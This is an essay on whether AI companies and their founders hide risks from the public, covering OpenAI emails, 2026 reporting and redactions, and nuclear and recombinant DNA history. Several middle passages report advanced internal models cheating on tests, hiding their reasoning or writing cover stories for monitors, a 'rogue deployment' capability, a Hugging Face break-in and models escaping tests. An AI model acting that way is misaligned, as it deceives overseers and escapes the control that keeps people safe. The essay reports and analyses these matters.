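The founders were less forthcoming about how soon they expected AGI. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that AI hardware would probably become ten times faster every year for four or five years, and that the world "is not prepared for the drastic changes" this would bring. Within three years he expected AI to solve robotics completely, prove a long-unproven theorem and win programming competitions consistently. In as little as four years, each overnight experiment might use so much computing power that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", if somebody had the right algorithm. He thought finding it would take another two to four years of experiments.

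OpenAI (2024) published this message more than seven years later, in a blog post defending itself against Musk. Supporters of the disclosure view want companies to publish dated, specific forecasts like this one, because outsiders could have checked it. They would have found mistakes, since robotics was nowhere near solved by July 2020.

Sutskever was also writing to OpenAI's main donor. In the same email he asked to increase the company's stock of graphics processors from 600 to 5,000, which would cost $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run them for a year. He had a reason to exaggerate, but he seems to have believed what he wrote. The following January, Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might really happen within ten years, and listed this among the results of their fundraising.

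A message from April 2018 is harder to dismiss as salesmanship. OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2 was improving fast. Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who kept Musk informed, reported after a conversation with Altman that this progress was making people inside the company worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. OpenAI's Charter, published earlier that month, contained no forecast of when AGI would arrive. By Zilis's account, people were more anxious in private than the public document suggested. But her account of their feelings was secondhand, and she gave no reason for keeping quiet about them.

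Brockman wanted to be more alarming in public. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI should communicate that it was unwilling to destroy the world in a race to build AGI, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He put this under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool. His fear seems to have been both sincere and useful to the company.

In private, the founders worried most that one person might control AGI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". Two months later The New York Times asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called his fears "hysterical". In his prepared reply, Musk expressed the same fear more calmly and did not name DeepMind. He described AI as a double-edged sword whose power no single company or person should control.

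In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they had the same worry about him, because the structure he wanted for a new company could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship. Altman told the court in 2026 that the founders had once asked Musk what would happen to that control when he died. Bloomberg reports that, according to Altman, Musk replied that he hadn't thought about it much but might pass it to his children.

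Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they had not spoken earlier because they were afraid of damaging the relationship, lowering Musk's and Altman's opinion of them, or losing the two men as partners. They also admitted that they had not seriously considered what success would mean, because doing so "seemed so hubristic". This is unusually good evidence for the disbelief view. Even people whose job was to build AGI found it embarrassing to take the prospect seriously, and they said so in a letter whose other contents were likely to drive away their main donor.

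### Musk, Page and the word "specieist"

Musk told a different story about OpenAI's origin when he testified in April 2026. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he described a 2015 meeting at which Google co-founder Larry Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. Musk worried that Page was not taking the risks seriously, and Page called him a "specieist", meaning that he put human beings ahead of any future digital life. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because of this insult.

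Accounts disagree about when Elon Musk and Larry Page quarrelled. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, placed the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013. Musk then urged Hassabis not to sell DeepMind to Google, which bought it anyway. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* follows a New York Times account that placed the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015.

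The date of the insult affects Musk's claim about OpenAI. He turned 44 on 28 June 2015, but Altman had proposed the lab on 25 May and sent his detailed plan on 24 June. If the insult came at Musk's 44th birthday party, it was probably too late to inspire the idea, though it could have made him more determined. The 2013 date fits his story better. The two friends may also have had the argument more than once.

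None of these accounts includes Page's own version. The closest thing to it is in *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the organisers in Puerto Rico. Tegmark describes Page and Musk arguing at a party. He writes that Page thought digital life was a natural and desirable next step in evolution, worried that paranoia about AI would delay its benefits, and did call Musk "specieist". Tegmark published this long before the trial, so Musk did not invent the insult for the jury. But Tegmark was not a neutral witness, because Musk had given $10 million to the institute Tegmark helped to run.

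If Tegmark is right, Page came closer to the reassurance view than anyone else in this record, although he feared that talk of doom would cause a backlash and delay, rather than panic. But by every account he was optimistic in private too, so he was not hiding a darker opinion. He expected utopia, which gave him an honest reason to want less talk of doom.

Musk's private opinions also matched his public ones, by his own account. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports his claim that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and that he talked about AI safety to "anyone and everyone". His brother told him it was a "buzzkill". This account fits the disbelief view, since it describes Musk speaking openly to people who were bored by the subject. But Musk was the plaintiff, so he had an interest in the jury hearing it.

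Musk and Page may have fallen out over hiring rather than the future of humanity. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* quotes Musk as saying that Page stopped seeing him because Musk had personally recruited one of Google's scientists, whom Fortune identifies as Sutskever.

### The trial and the limits of the record

Most of these emails are public because Musk sued. In 2024 he accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the charitable purpose he had donated for, and he later sought more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

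Musk lost his case against OpenAI on 18 May. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. According to Fortune (2026), the time limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict therefore does not show which of the founders was telling the truth. PBS reported that Musk called it a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal.

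The trial was also a poor place to learn what the founders had feared. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Musk still told the jury about his "extreme concerns", but the lawyers were arguing about a charity and its money and had little reason to look for emails about what the public should know.

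None of the emails in the collection mentions a fear that the public would panic. The founders cited other reasons for keeping things quiet, including misuse, recruitment, the timing of a launch, and fear of offending one another. How much this tells us depends on who chose the emails. OpenAI released its first small selection in March 2024 and warned Musk that more would emerge if he continued the case, according to Fortune (2024). It titled its second selection, released that December, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. A company trying to prove this will not spend much space on its founders' views about public opinion.

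The lawsuit gives some protection against selective publication, because each side had reason to reveal what embarrassed the other. If Altman had written that ordinary people must never find out about the danger, Musk's lawyers would have wanted to show it to a jury, and OpenAI's lawyers would have done the same to Musk. But neither side would gain by publishing an opinion that embarrassed both men equally, and they had agreed about a good deal in 2015. Even so, their plan to delay the letter on regulation came out, though it made them both look bad.

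Black bars cover several passages. One of the longest follows a July 2017 list in which Brockman wrote that OpenAI must stay a non-profit until the end of that year, turn to a for-profit structure in 2018, and become a "government project" at some unknown date. The hidden lines might concern national security or a supplier's prices. The founders also kept some subjects out of writing. When fundraising and hardware came up in December 2018, Altman told Musk that he would "prefer not to put either of those in email" and suggested that they meet.

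An example with invented figures shows how much these gaps matter. Suppose that, before reading the emails, someone put the chance that fear of public panic was an important motive for the founders at 50%. If such a motive had a 60% chance of leaving a trace in the published emails, finding none would lower the estimate to 29%. If the lawyers' choices and the redactions reduced the chance of a trace to 20%, the estimate would fall only to 44%. The emails are evidence against the idea that OpenAI's founders kept quiet to prevent panic, but they are strong evidence only if the selection is fairly representative.

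The collection reveals even less about Google, which employed many of the leading AI researchers at the time, because Musk did not sue Google and hardly any of its internal messages are included. OpenAI's founders described Google as rich, full of talent and likely to win, but they were competing with it for staff. Page and Hassabis's discussions of superintelligence after Google bought DeepMind could be more revealing than anything Altman wrote to Musk, but almost none of them are public.

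## What companies know before the public does

When Sam Altman and Elon Musk planned OpenAI in 2015, they had fears and forecasts but no advanced AI to study. Anyone who had read Nick Bostrom's book knew roughly as much about the subject as they did. AI companies now have evidence that outsiders cannot get from a book, because they test and use models they have not released.

People who study only the public models can misjudge the pace of AI progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, someone could argue that progress had kept its old pace apart from one jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos. That argument fails when recent internal models are included, which raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

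The public sometimes sees what an unreleased model has done without being able to examine the model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also carried out the Hugging Face break-in.

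### Contracts and the right to warn

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI soon released most former employees from the promise.

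OpenAI did not explain why it had wanted the promise, and Altman said the clause about shares should never have been there. Companies in many industries ask for similar promises to protect their reputations. This reflects a broad worry about public opinion, which covers ordinary workplace complaints as much as warnings about superintelligence.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about what their systems could do, how adequate their safeguards were and how likely various harms were, but had only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. Whistleblower laws were little help, because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts,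 and many of the risks involved nothing illegal.

The signatories asked each company to commit to four principles:

1. It would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money that employees had earned.
2. It would give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
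3. It would support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. It would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The principle on confidential information requires the largest concession from a company, because an employee would judge whether the other channels had failed. But it is also the most likely to give the public evidence as well as opinions.

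A California law in force since January 2026 grants part of this. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and it does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

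The European Union's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, go further because they can protect a worker who goes public after the authorities have failed to act, or when the danger is imminent. But they still depend on a breach of the law, so they do not fully address the signatories' complaint about risks that are legal.

### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

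On 24 November 2026 Mills reported for Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

Part of the difficulty is that companies train models by trial and error and reward them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at passing by cheating. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a cover story for whoever is monitoring them.

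Her sources want to hold the models back because they are dangerous. People could misuse them, and developers could lose control of them, which could do harm even if every user were honest. The companies have partly disclosed these dangers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI do what people intend) at Anthropic, wrote on X in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI made an announcement the same month, before the broad release of its Astra model, that the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company said it would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

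OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Keeping the best models inside the companies would also widen the gap between what companies know and what the public knows, even if nobody wanted secrecy. Customers and university researchers find faults in a released model by using it. If a company never released its best model, they would have to rely on the company's own account of it, or on an inspector the company let in.

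Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many" employees could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. Worried employees are probably also more willing to talk to a reporter. But their general fear matches what Hubinger has said under his own name. The public does not know which models failed which tests, or how badly. Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, so the gap in understanding may be partly between researchers and their own bosses.

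### Preparing for a public revolt

The best evidence that AI executives fear the public is an Axios report of 9 October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. Curi (2026) wrote that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely kind was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. They expected such an attack to turn an already wary public further against AI, its leaders and President Trump, who has been reluctant to regulate it.

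The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI. They also expected Congress to struggle to do so, because much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure and anyone can already download many capable models. They prepared mostly by hurrying to educate members of Congress. Executives knew regulation could not pass at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

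An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company runs "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Neither company said why it keeps its planning private, though most organisations would keep such plans to themselves.

The executives feared a backlash rather than panic, and voters would have some justification for turning against AI if it had cut off their water. Planning for a revolt also does not show that the companies are hiding dangers to prevent one. Teaching legislators about AI is a form of disclosure, although the companies can choose what to leave out.

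Many insiders also told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. A bank or a hospital could use a forecast like that. The public heard it only through a reporter, who didn't name the insiders, so none of them will be accountable for the forecast if no such event has happened by the end of October 2027.

### One resignation and three dismissals

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who said that executives choose their words "to sound sensible", announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report.

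According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that Coxon also complained that Anthropic was racing to be first because it believed it was the only responsible developer.

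Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. His public reply makes it hard to argue that Anthropic was hiding its employees' fears. Both men were giving opinions, however, and in the remarks that MPR News and Stanciuc quote, neither cited an internal test or measurement that a reader could check.

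Confidential information was central to the dispute at OpenAI a few weeks later. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI and that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

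OpenAI said it fired the three researchers because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company did not disclose the violations or link the dismissals to METR. On 9 October, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

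The researchers disagreed in a four-page letter and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT staff had not removed it when she told them she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, concerns about whether OpenAI could still monitor Astra. Their letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

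Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has published no evidence and employers often have legal reasons not to discuss staff. Both accounts might be partly true, since the three could have broken rules that OpenAI enforces less strictly against people who cause it less trouble. Even if a warning to METR had been the real reason, California's law might not have helped Korbak, because it protects reports to officials and managers, and METR is neither.

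The three said the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. Yet the day after the Journal's report, *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) described a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI and other companies who openly challenged executives and influenced policy. The companies need these scientists and cannot easily replace them, so a program manager may have more reason to be afraid than they do.

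OpenAI had disclosed a good deal about the break-in itself. It announced the incident in July, and METR released a detailed report in late August. Anthropic made a similar announcement about its own models within about a week of OpenAI's, and both companies paused some of their testing.

### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

METR, which can see models that the public cannot, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report in the spring of 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

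The companies set conditions on this access. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September, it noted that Anthropic could review and edit the text, though METR approved the final version. Much of the evidence also came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member.

METR had far more information for its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's list, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes data on several stages of training, the computing power used, internal models' scores, forecasts for a future model and staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

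Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

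The redactions matter more because METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers know which interpretation METR found most convincing but cannot test the others against the evidence. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the study but wants Congress to demand the full report, and he credits Piper with the idea of a subpoena. Members of Congress could read the evidence in confidence, which would address most of Anthropic's concern about rivals.

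METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

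METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. At that speed, a year's worth of progress takes about 185 days, compared with 182 or 183 at exactly two. The public sentence was accurate as a central estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to a speed-up of two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but also thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

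This comparison is better evidence of a gap between private and public statements than most of the founders' emails, because both versions came from the same company in the same month and addressed the same question. The gap was small, and outsiders know about it only because Anthropic gave METR the private version and let it publish the comparison.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic 2026) that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They advised everyone to move to those standards faster, and said they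 would move their own systems by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

The statement does not name the affected algorithms. The companies also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and restricted access to the findings. They did not explicitly give a reason, but they were evidently worried about misuse, since they said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had already told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

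Anthropic had been much more open about a similar discovery in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail how one of its models had helped find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. If Anthropic had mainly feared alarming the public, it would have had reason to keep quiet both times. Instead it published the July method, which criminals could do little with, and issued only a warning about the other discovery, which might have been more useful to them.

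Concern about misuse explains some parts of the statement better than others. Publishing the dates might help an attacker guess how hard the discoveries were, but without them outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". When officials and executives agreed on the wording, they may also have discussed how people would react, but no record of those talks is public.

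### How often companies cite the public

No company in these cases said that it had withheld something because people might panic or turn against AI. The reasons on record are concern about rivals for the METR redactions, confidentiality for the dismissals and, by clear implication, concern about misuse for the cryptography. Fear of the public appears once, in Curi's report, as a reason to prepare and to lobby.

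This count is weaker evidence than it looks. A company that feared a backlash probably wouldn't say so, because saying so could help cause one, and "confidential information" can cover almost any motive. The companies' public disclosures are better evidence. They announced that their models had escaped from tests, that Astra was dangerous in the wrong hands and that some of the internet's cryptography was unsound. A company determined to keep the public calm would have hidden those facts first. It might have failed to keep them secret, though, because Hugging Face could have reported the break-in itself and the US government had already referred to the cryptographic discoveries on 2 December.

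Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" left out that the true figure might exceed two. Of the omissions, this is the hardest to explain by concern about rivals or misuse. A competitor would have learned almost nothing from the admission, and Anthropic let METR publish the comparison three months later. The company may have worried about how regulators, investors or the public would interpret the admission, especially as it was preparing to sell shares. Or its staff may simply have reported their best estimate and left out their doubts.

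## Whether public alarm has stopped useful technologies before

People who want to reassure the public about AI rely on the claim that frightened people have turned against useful technologies before. They usually cite nuclear power and genetically modified food, which did meet lasting opposition. Gene splicing is a useful comparison because the scientists who invented it raised the alarm themselves, and their field recovered within a few years.

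### The reactor study that stayed in the files

In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. *Controlling the Atom*, the official history by Mazuzan and Walker, describes the commission's persistent effort to protect the public without imposing rules that would hold back the industry's growth.

In 1957, while Congress was preparing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents, its atomic energy committee asked how bad an accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in a report known as WASH-740. They estimated that 3,400 people could die and property damage could reach $7 billion if a large reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The Atomic Energy Commission published these figures and added that experts put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million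 per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure.

Opponents of nuclear power quoted WASH-740 for years. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that a later AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, called it an "albatross around our necks". Wellock, the historian of the agency that took over the AEC's safety work, also writes that refuting the report became a priority and that the congressional committee asked for an update in 1964. This was a mistake from the industry's point of view. Because reactors had grown, the new worst case rose to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage, according to Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

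The AEC tried to pair these numbers with a reassuringly low probability of an accident, but couldn't find an estimate it believed. A contractor with little data concluded that a reactor would have a major accident at most once every 500 years on average. At that rate, a country with 1,000 reactors could have two a year. A second estimate ranged from one accident in a hundred million years of reactor operation to one in ten thousand trillion. The AEC's staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

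The anti-nuclear group WISE International says the AEC covered up the results for eight years because it feared more opposition to new reactors. Wellock puts more weight on the failed attempt to calculate probabilities, and says the update was unpublished but not secret. Both accounts can be true, since the AEC wanted a probability largely to make the death toll less alarming. In November 1974, The New York Times reported that the agency's files showed it had repeatedly tried over ten years to suppress its own scientists' safety findings.

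Wellock describes a dispute in 1972 and 1973 over whether to commission a new study. The AEC's general manager hoped the study would "bury" WASH-740. James Ramey, an influential commissioner, did not want anyone to calculate deaths until the probabilities were convincing. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he quipped. Ramey was talking about the new study, not explaining what had happened in 1965, though he remembered it well. In these remarks, officials privately expressed the reassurance view, and OpenAI's published emails contain nothing like them.

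Experts had also become less sure of their case that reactors were safe. Until 1966 they had counted on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity whatever happened to the reactor. While reviewing two large new plants, they realised that a melting core might break through it. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that they could no longer call widespread damage impossible, so they had to argue that it was very improbable. The manufacturer General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down in an emergency at less than one in 400 trillion, but Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, told his superiors that these were "fake probabilities".

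The AEC released the update in 1973. Wellock attributes the release to a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups who had threatened to sue, while WISE International attributes it to a freedom of information request by the Union of Concerned Scientists. To limit the damage, the AEC relied on Norman Rasmussen, the MIT engineering professor leading the new study. That September, he told Congress that the old worst cases were "far from reality" and that he expected his own results to be fairly favourable. He had done little of the analysis when the AEC approved the study that May.

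His draft of August 1974 found that an accident would do much less harm than Brookhaven had feared. But it put the overall chance of a serious accident at one in 17,000, when the experts had been saying one in a million. With 1,000 reactors, that would mean one serious accident every 17 years instead of one every 1,000 years. The main dangers were small leaks, human error and faults that disabled several safety systems at once. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania exposed weaknesses of this kind, regulators used the findings. The AEC had wanted a public relations document, but the draft identified problems to fix, which the AEC might have learned about sooner if it had worried less about how the numbers would look.

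The opposition began before the update's release. A federal court had ruled against the AEC in 1971 for neglecting environmental hazards, and in 1972 critics accused it of silencing a staff member who disagreed with its position. The release then gave opponents evidence for their claims about the agency. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, and public support for nuclear power declined through the rest of the decade.

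### Protesters or the price of reactors

American utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, so the industry was in deep trouble before Three Mile Island. The slump began soon after the AEC released its update, but it also followed the 1973 oil crisis. Growth in electricity demand, which had been about 7% a year, slowed sharply, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for ten-year projects. Many utilities no longer needed the plants they had ordered. In 1983 a public power consortium in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two unfinished reactors it had abandoned.

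Opposition and cost are hard to separate because opponents can raise the cost. Suppose a utility has borrowed $2 billion at 10% interest for a plant that is nearly complete. A lawsuit that delays the opening by four years adds about $930 million in interest. Four years spent replacing faulty pipes would add the same amount, so the final cost does not show whether opponents caused the increase. Some of the stricter rules that opponents demanded also addressed real faults, and the money spent on meeting those rules paid for safer reactors.

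Public opposition did stop a few nuclear plants. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island cost around $6 billion, but local officials refused to help plan an evacuation, and in 1989 its owner agreed to close it before it had ever run at full power. France also had large protests but built more than fifty reactors. Its utility was state-owned, and its central government gave opponents few chances to interfere. In the United States, weak demand and high costs were probably the main obstacles to nuclear power in the mid-1970s, while opposition made later plants more expensive and ended some that might have survived.

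Germany is a clearer case, because the reactors it voted to close after Fukushima were already built and working. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that burning more fossil fuel to replace the reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. People who fear a backlash against AI are right that a backlash can cause deaths. But the Germans who demonstrated in 2011 were responding to an accident, which nuclear engineers could not have prevented by keeping quiet about the risks.

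### How biologists warned about their own work

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist on Long Island, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned to object. Berg was indignant at first, but he consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment.

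Two years later, researchers at a conference heard that a new enzyme made it easy to join DNA from different organisms. They voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the hazards, and to publish the letter. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself. They announced the request at a press conference. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

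These biologists told the public roughly what they told each other, which some of their colleagues thought unwise. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, worried that the debate would "disturb the public unnecessarily" and lead to harmful restrictions on research, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson (1991) reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the organisers invited sixteen journalists, who agreed to file nothing until the meeting was over. The journalists could use tape recorders to prepare their stories but could not broadcast the tapes. The organisers made their own recording, which any speaker could ask them to stop, though nobody did. The meeting was far more open than the AAAI panel's private meeting at Asilomar in 2009 or the 2015 AI meeting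 in Puerto Rico, which excluded reporters.

The participants were still experts, and they mostly discussed laboratory safety. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that such decisions required public participation. The participants received copies but did not formally discuss it. Lawyers had more effect when, on the last evening, they explained who might be liable if somebody fell ill and predicted that the government would want a say. WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* quotes one of them, Alexander Capron, recalling the warning that if scientists did not take the lead in being careful, "there would be others who would step in".

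The next morning the participants agreed to end the pause and match each type of experiment to a level of containment. Only four or five voted against it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted the plan as interim rules the following day. Most newspaper coverage was respectful.

### The hearings in Cambridge

Serious opposition began a year later, after Harvard University was much less candid than Berg had been. Harvard wanted a laboratory with P3 containment, the second-highest level, for recombinant DNA research. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting in the classified notices of a local paper. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that the notice described plans to "renovate" space for work on animal cells, tumours and viruses, but did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. But several Harvard biologists thought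 the laboratory unsafe, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to observe the university's review. In June a local weekly made the dispute its cover story, and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, called a hearing.

Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard, and he talked to the press about incurable diseases and Frankenstein. He also raised sensible points. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records him telling the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople who did not know the abbreviations. He asked whether the experiments would be safer in an isolated place than in one of the most crowded cities in the country.

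After a second packed hearing, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month pause. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the pause covered only experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment, but Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work. The council later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

The council also asked for a citizens' review board. In a letter to the council, the city manager (City of Cambridge, 1976) rejected appointing a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral members because he thought it would create antagonism. The board included a nun, an engineer and a community activist. Its members visited laboratories, listened to more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between two Nobel prize winners. They then recommended that the research go ahead under rules somewhat stricter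 than the federal ones. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that the council's vote in February 1977 was unanimous and that even Vellucci supported the ordinance. Its text required each institution to prepare a manual of its procedures and banned only the experiments that needed the highest level of containment.

The residents were frightened, some of them by exaggerated claims, but nobody panicked in the strict sense. Once the residents had time and information, they chose to allow nearly all of the research.

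### What the alarm cost the biologists

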